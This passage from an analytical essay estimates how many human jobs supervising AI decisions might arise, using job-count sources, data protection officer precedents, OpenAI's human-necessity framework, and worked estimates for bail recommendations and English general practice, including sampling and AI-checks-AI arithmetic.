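US laboratories that examine cervical smears provide a better model. Everyone who reads the slides must score at least 90% on a yearly test, normally of ten slides. Even this is a crude measure. If each answer were simply right or wrong, someone who classified 85% of slides correctly would pass a ten-slide test 54% of the time, but a 100-slide test only about 10% of the time. A useful certificate for AI supervisors would need a similarly large number of cases, including some in which the AI was correct.

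### Pay and monotony

US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2024 show how much pay varies among older jobs supervising machines. Median pay was more than $200,000 a year for airline pilots and about $120,000 for nuclear reactor operators, but less than $50,000 for people who run metal and plastic machinery. Pilots and reactor operators need years of training and a licence, and their mistakes can kill people. Machine operators are easier to replace, and their mistakes may only spoil a batch of parts.

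Pay will probably vary among AI supervisors for the same reasons. A surgeon overseeing a robot will be well paid because few people can take over the operation. Someone who checks whether an AI copied an address correctly will earn less, because anyone who can read can do the job and another AI will soon be able to do it too. Liability for the result may also raise pay, but only for supervisors who can refuse work they consider unsafe.

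Whether the work is interesting depends more on how the employer divides it up. A pharmacist who receives only the cases an AI couldn't settle has varied and difficult work, but may find it exhausting without easy cases in between. One who approves hundreds of nearly identical renewals a day is bored and likely to miss the rare bad one. Armstrong and Shah found that companies had made very different choices about how to use generative AI, so managers partly decide how monotonous the work is. The two researchers recommend displays that show what the system is doing, jobs in which people can learn and move up, and training in judgement.

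Paying reviewers per case rewards less careful work. A reviewer who earns $2 per case makes $40 an hour by spending three minutes on each and $120 an hour by spending one. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, though a daily quota can restore it.

Rotating staff between tasks makes dull checking more bearable and probably more accurate. EU rules say that airport screeners facing a constant flow of bags should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes before spending at least ten minutes on something else. Keeping one X-ray screen in constant use therefore takes at least one and a half people, although they can do other work, such as searching bags, in between. A hospital could alternate reviewing AI output with seeing patients, which would also keep its supervisors in practice.

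## How many jobs supervision could create

No official statistic counts the people who supervise AI decisions, and published totals for "AI jobs" mostly cover people who build or use AI systems. An estimate therefore has to start from the number of decisions and the time each review takes. This method gives about 70 to 400 full-time equivalent jobs supervising release recommendations in US bail cases, and about 500 to 1,500 for a tenth of family doctors' consultations in England. In both examples, AI removes more hours of work than supervising it adds.

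### What the job counts include

Many counts of AI jobs rely on adverts collected by the data company Lightcast. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) counts an advert if it lists at least one AI-related skill, which can be in ethics or governance as well as programming. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) also counts Lightcast adverts that ask for AI skills. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, used Lightcast's US adverts but trained a model to pick out only the jobs that help to build AI.

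Two British counts use other methods. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026) combines job adverts and patents with a long-term employment forecast. The UK technology department's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) covers AI assurance firms, which test AI systems or advise on their risks.

| Source | Count | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 1.12 million US adverts in 2025, up 66% in a year | Anyone whose job advert asks for AI skills |
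| Rathinam and Kinoshita | 331,445 US adverts in 2025 and 519,000 workers in March 2026 | People who design, train or deploy AI systems |
| Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio | 158,000 UK jobs in 2024, rising to 3.9 million by 2035 | People who create AI, apply it in technical work or use it in their field |
| DSIT | 12,572 employees at 524 UK firms in 2024 | Staff of firms that supply AI assurance |

PwC counted more than three times as many adverts as Rathinam and Kinoshita did for the same country and year, because it used a broader definition. When Rathinam and Kinoshita applied their research centre's previous definition, which was based on occupation alone, they counted nearly 28 million AI workers instead of 519,000.

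None of these counts is designed to include judges who correct AI drafts or doctors who approve AI-written prescriptions. A hospital that wants a pharmacist to check an AI's work might advertise for a licensed pharmacist without mentioning AI, so the post would not be counted as an AI job. Most of the people counted build or use AI and never review decisions about defendants or patients.

The British projection of 3.9 million jobs would require growth of about 34% a year for 11 years. Even if it came true, the figure would mostly measure how many people work with AI, rather than how many supervise its decisions. A judge with an AI clerk and a marketing manager who writes slogans with AI might both count as using AI in their field.

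### Governance, risk and audit

Jobs in AI governance and assurance are closer to supervision, but they mostly involve auditing whole systems. Of the 524 British assurance firms, which sell advice, training and technical tools, 225 are AI developers and only 84 specialise in assurance. The trade association techUK, in *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, still put the workforce at over 12,000 in 2026 and noted that it has no professional body or agreed standard of competence.

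The privacy association IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. In the resulting *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, but only 8% said it was recruiting an AI governance professional. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people for this work over the following year. That figure includes lawyers, privacy officers and other existing staff who take on the work, so not all of them would be new jobs.

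The pay-data company Pave found that between October 2023 and early 2026, internal auditors grew from 0.057% to 0.089% of jobs at the more than 9,000 companies it tracks, an increase of 32 auditors per 100,000 jobs. In the Miami Herald's *The AI boom's quiet hiring spree*, Pave attributed this to companies needing to check decisions influenced by AI. But internal auditors also examine spending, fraud and safety, so AI probably explains only some of the increase.

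The word "audit" can mislead. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) describes an analysis of 50,000 adverts in which "audit" means checking financial statements. One of the accounting firms pointed out that a single advert can cover several posts and firms also fill vacancies by retraining staff, so even a perfect count of adverts would not give the number of new jobs.

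GSDC, an organisation that sells professional certificates, gives a smaller count. Its *AI Risk & Compliance 2026* (2026) found 1,217 distinct job adverts in this field, most often for AI compliance officers, model risk managers and leaders of "responsible AI" teams. People in these jobs test AI systems and set rules for them, but don't usually approve individual decisions.

### The 170 million new jobs

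The most quoted forecast is much larger. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* predicts that employers will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. Tech Jack Solutions, a website on AI governance, repeats these figures and places governance "squarely on the creation side".

The forecast covers changes from many causes, including ageing populations, the move to cleaner energy and economic growth. The occupations with the largest expected gains include farm workers, delivery drivers and building workers. The Forum attributes only about 11 million of the new jobs, and 9 million of the lost ones, to AI and information processing. Those 11 million include jobs building AI and jobs using it to make new products, and the Forum does not give a separate figure for supervisors.

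### What happened with data protection officers

Data protection officers (DPOs) are a better guide to how a legal duty turns into jobs. Since May 2018, the GDPR has required public bodies, and companies that monitor people or process sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one. DPOs monitor whether their organisation follows privacy law but don't review individual decisions, so they are little help in estimating how long a review takes. They are much more useful as evidence of how employers respond when required to name a responsible person.

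In *Study: At least 28,000 DPOs needed to meet GDPR requirements*, IAPP forecast 24,000 data protection officers (DPOs) in companies and 4,000 in government. For the government figure, it divided 19 million public administration employees into agencies of 1,000 people and assumed five agencies would share each DPO. Pfeifle and Heimes, also writing for IAPP, later raised the forecast to at least 75,000 worldwide. Peters (2016), in *75,000 Data Protection Officers Needed By 2018 To Handle EU Law*, reported that two-thirds of them would be outside the EU and warned readers not to expect that many new job listings.

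The number of appointments far exceeded the forecasts. After about a year, Fennessy estimated in another IAPP study that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a DPO. By 2023 the number had passed 700,000, according to *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators. That is 25 times the original forecast of 28,000.

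Registrations of data protection officers (DPOs) outnumber full-time jobs, because one DPO can serve several organisations and not all DPOs work full-time. Fennessy found that almost 52,000 French organisations had registered just under 18,000 DPOs, or about 2.9 organisations per DPO. In the European Data Protection Board's surveys, the share of DPOs who worked full-time ranged from about 8% in one country to 83% in another.

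French data allow a rough conversion from the number of data protection officers (DPOs) to full-time jobs. CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports the answers of 2,390 DPOs to a questionnaire in November 2025. Among those who worked inside an organisation or a group of organisations, 85% did the job part-time, and 60% spent a quarter or less of their working time on it. If this 60% spend an eighth of their time on the role on average, the other 25% who are part-time spend half, and the 15% who are full-time spend all of it, the average is 0.35 of a full-time job.

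CNIL (2026) counted 109,249 French organisations with a DPO in 2025. If each DPO still serves 2.9 organisations, about 38,000 DPOs do the work of about 13,000 full-time employees, or one full-time employee for every eight organisations. At the same ratio, 700,000 registrations across Europe would correspond to about 85,000 full-time employees. That is about three times the original forecast, but only an eighth of the number of registrations.

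Not all of those 85,000 are new full-time jobs either. About 70% of DPOs in the EDPB's surveys were on the organisation's own staff, and many had other duties. Germany accounted for close to 200,000 of the 500,000 organisations in 2019, and German law had required DPOs before the GDPR did. These figures don't show how many of the 85,000 were new full-time hires.

AI oversight may follow the same course, since 71% of the French DPOs said they would be willing to take on compliance with the AI Act. An organisation that gave its DPO this work would have someone responsible for AI without hiring anyone. Established teams can also shrink. ISACA, the association for technology auditors, reported in January 2026 that the median privacy team in its survey had gone from eight people to five in a year.

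### OpenAI's "human necessity"

OpenAI has tried to work out which jobs will still need a person when AI can do much of the work. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) rates more than 900 US occupations on how much of the work AI could do, whether the job requires a human, and how much demand would grow if the service became cheaper.

The second measure, *human necessity*, has three forms. Regulatory and accountability necessity applies when a licensed person must approve a decision or someone must answer for the result, as with judges and lawyers. Relational necessity applies when the service depends on trust or care, as in teaching. Physical necessity applies when someone has to act in the real world, as a plumber does.

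The measure that makes judges seem safe records whether a job needs a person, but not how many people it needs. AI could do most of the work of court reporters, who transcribe hearings, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript. If a transcript used to take a reporter ten hours and now takes two to check and certify, the same number of transcripts needs only a fifth as many reporters, even though a person still certifies every one.

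Richmond accepts this point and predicts that 24% of US jobs are in occupations that will "reorganize", meaning they will still need people but may employ fewer of them. OpenAI's shorter account, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), puts lawyers in this group. Judges probably belong there too, because court work is highly exposed to AI and cheaper rulings would not produce many more lawsuits.

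It is less clear whether jobs for clinicians would grow. OpenAI suggests that jobs for mental-health counsellors and some other health workers could, while Richmond's method tends to produce low estimates of how much demand for health work responds to price. Both could be right, because many people who want counselling can't afford it and a lower price could increase demand, but it wouldn't change how many people need treatment for appendicitis.

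OpenAI has an interest in the finding that only 18% of jobs face a high short-term risk of automation, because it makes the technology the company sells easier to defend. OpenAI also used its own models to rate human necessity and to estimate how demand would respond to prices. Richmond calls the demand estimates rough indicators and says the job categories show where pressure may appear but are not a forecast. The report's argument that necessary workers can still lose their jobs doesn't favor OpenAI, and it is more useful than the percentages.

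### An estimate for bail and general practice

A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of decisions by the time each review takes, then subtracts the work that people no longer do. The two examples here assume that a person reviews every decision and that each full-time employee spends 1,600 hours a year on reviews. They leave out idle time, which would raise the figures. The staffing formula for robotaxis and other AI systems does allow for it.

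The court task is preparing a recommendation on whether to release an arrested person before trial. New Jersey's courts scored just over 37,000 people in 2024. The state has about 2.8% of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would mean scoring about 1.3 million people a year. We assume that an officer needs an hour to check the record and write the recommendation without AI, or 5, 15 or 30 minutes to review a draft with AI.

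The medical task is a consultation with a family doctor in England. Patients have about 160 million appointments with these doctors a year, according to NHS England. In this scenario, an AI interviews the patient in a tenth of them, or 16 million, and proposes a diagnosis and a plan for the doctor to review. An ordinary appointment takes about ten minutes. In the middle case the review takes six, because physicians who reviewed cases from Google's g-AMIE chatbot needed about 40% less time than for a full consultation. The review takes three minutes in the low case and nine in the high case.

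| Task and case | Minutes per review | Supervision created (full-time equivalents) | Work removed (full-time equivalents) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, low | 5 | 70 | 810 | −740 |
| Bail, middle | 15 | 200 | 810 | −610 |
| Bail, high | 30 | 410 | 810 | −400 |
| General practice, low | 3 | 500 | 1,670 | −1,170 |
| General practice, middle | 6 | 1,000 | 1,670 | −670 |
| General practice, high | 9 | 1,500 | 1,670 | −170 |

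A claim that AI had created 1,000 full-time jobs' worth of supervision in English general practice could be true even though the same change had removed 1,670 full-time jobs' worth of consultations. The number of doctors might not fall, because a health service with long waits could use the spare hours for other patients.

The volumes are the least certain part of these estimates. New Jersey sends many people home with a court date instead of jailing them, so its rate may be too low for other states. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 7.6 million admissions to local jails in the year to June 2023. If every admission led to a release recommendation, the bail figures would be almost six times as large, and the middle case would be about 1,200 full-time equivalents of supervision. That estimate is too high because some of those people were jailed to serve sentences. The medical figures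 would double if AI handled a fifth of appointments instead of a tenth.

Some US counties have no staff who prepare release recommendations. In those counties, the AI would not remove any work, and any time spent reviewing its drafts would be extra work. But the reviewer would often be the judge, who would take on a new duty.

Most of this supervision would be spread too thinly to create separate jobs. In the middle bail case, 200 full-time equivalents across about 3,100 counties would be roughly two hours a week in each. England has about 6,200 general practices, so 1,000 full-time equivalents would be about five hours a week in each. A small county or practice would give those hours to someone it already employs, as most French organisations did with data protection. Only large courts and clinics, or central offices serving many small ones, would have enough reviews to fill a post.

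### How much volume would have to grow

AI can still increase employment if it leads to enough extra work. Let s be the time a review takes as a share of the time the task took without AI. If the number of cases grows by a fraction g, total hours rise only if

(1 + g) × s > 1

which is the same as

g > 1 / s − 1

If a review takes 60% of the former time (s = 0.6), the number of cases must grow by more than 67% before total hours rise. The 16 million English consultations would have to increase to almost 27 million. In the middle bail scenario, s is 0.25, so more than four times as many people would have to need a recommendation. Making recommendations cheaper would not cause that increase.

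| Review time as a share of former time | Growth in cases needed to keep total hours the same |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 25% | 300% |
| 10% | 900% |

Whether growth on this scale is likely depends partly on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price fell by the same percentage as the doctor's time per case and elasticity stayed constant, total hours would rise only if elasticity were above 1. Richmond's estimates are 0.8 for home health aides and 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers. At 0.8, if price and time per case both fell by 40%, the number of cases would rise by about 50%, but total hours would still fall by about 10%.

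Prices will usually fall by less than the time saved, because a clinic also pays for rent, equipment and the AI. If the doctor's time is half the cost, a 40% saving in time lowers the price by only 20%. Elasticity would then have to be about 2.3, higher than any estimate in Richmond's chart.

Price is a poor guide to demand in some services, though. An English patient pays nothing to see a family doctor but may wait weeks for an appointment. If AI shortened the wait, people who now give up might book one, and consultations could rise without a change in price. General practice therefore has a much better chance of reaching 67% growth than a bail court does.

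### Sampling, overseas staff and repealed duties

The estimates assume that a person checks every decision. Once an AI has a good record, an organisation will want to check only a sample, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. At Utah's final rate of 5–10%, the 1,000 full-time equivalents in English general practice would fall to 50–100, plus the time doctors spent on cases the AI referred to them. No other change here would remove as many supervisory jobs so quickly.

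Sampling is easier to justify when mistakes can be undone. A doctor who finds a bad prescription renewal a week later can usually change it, but a judge who finds a bad detention decision can't give the defendant that week back. Courts may therefore keep full review for longer than clinics, even when their AI is equally accurate.

Employers can also move supervision jobs abroad, as Waymo has done. Licences largely protect judges and doctors from this, but the people who prepare cases for them have less protection. If its privacy rules allowed it, a court could have workers in a lower-wage country do the first check of an AI's case summaries, and have the judge sign the ruling at home.

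Legal duties can disappear too. The German government has proposed repealing the country's own rules on appointing DPOs and relying only on the GDPR, which requires fewer organisations to have one, according to Inside Privacy's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers*. Oversight duties under the AI Act could also shrink if the proposed exemption for medical devices becomes law. A forecast that counts mandated posts as permanent is therefore too optimistic, although a hospital might still keep its reviewers if it feared being sued.

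### AI that checks AI

A second AI could do much of the checking and refer only disagreements to a person. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. The second AI checks them all, catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 correct decisions. A person then reviews 2,880 cases (900 real errors and 1,980 false alarms) instead of 100,000, which cuts human work by 97%. The second AI misses the other 100 errors.

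The strongest objection is that both systems may make the same mistakes. Developers train language models on similar text with similar methods, so two models can misread a statute in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) compared a large number of models and found that when two models both answered incorrectly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different companies reduced the problem but did not remove it.

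Suppose that the checker in the example makes the same mistake as the first system in half of the error cases and catches 90% of the rest. It now finds 450 errors and misses 550. The person's queue shrinks from 2,880 cases to 2,430, so the arrangement looks slightly better to a manager, although it is much more dangerous. Reviewing the disagreements can't reveal the problem, because both systems give the same wrong answer when they share an error.

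Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the cases on which the systems agree. They agree on 97,570 cases and are wrong on 550 of them, or about 0.56%. A sample of 1,000 would contain five or six errors on average, enough to show that the rate is well above the 0.1% the manager expected. At six minutes a case, checking the sample would take 100 hours. The referred cases would take another 243, so the two tasks together would need about a fifth of a full-time employee, compared with more than six full-time employees for a full human review.

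The sample works only if the person can recognise errors that both models missed. A reviewer with the same documents and a summary written by one of the models may miss them too. Examining the patient or hearing from the defendant takes longer, but that kind of review is also the hardest to replace with another AI.

### Cheaper services, new duties and demand for people

Cheaper services are the most promising source of growth. Many people go without a lawyer or a regular doctor, and an AI with a human supervisor might be the first help they could afford. If doctors spent six minutes reviewing each of 10 million AI consultations, one for each person who would otherwise have seen nobody, the reviews would fill 625 full-time jobs. Models of firms suggest that early AI can increase the need for experts while later, more capable AI reduces it, so this gain might shrink as the AI improves.

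The effect of new legal duties on jobs would be easier to predict if they specified staffing. The United States has about 6,100 hospitals, so a law requiring each to employ a full-time officer to monitor its AI would create at most about 6,100 posts. If the law required each hospital only to name an officer, and those officers spent as much time on the role as French data protection officers appear to, the work would amount to about 2,100 full-time jobs, many of them already filled by existing staff. Neither law would add staff to review individual diagnoses.

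A right to human review could also create work, but the amount depends on how many people use it. If 5% of the 16 million patients in the English example asked for an ordinary ten-minute appointment after the AI's interview, the appointments would take about 133,000 extra hours, equivalent to the work of 83 full-time doctors. If half of them asked, it would take the equivalent of 833 doctors. At that rate, the appointments would use up much of the time the AI had saved, and the health service might reasonably stop using it for those patients.

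Supervisory jobs grow only when people accept AI's involvement but they or the law still require someone to check the result. Richmond notes, however, that many people prefer to talk to a human customer service representative even where AI could do the job, and leaves this preference out of the strict measure of human necessity. A patient who refuses to deal with an AI needs a doctor, and parties who reject an AI arbitrator need a human one. These choices protect existing jobs but leave no AI decision to supervise.
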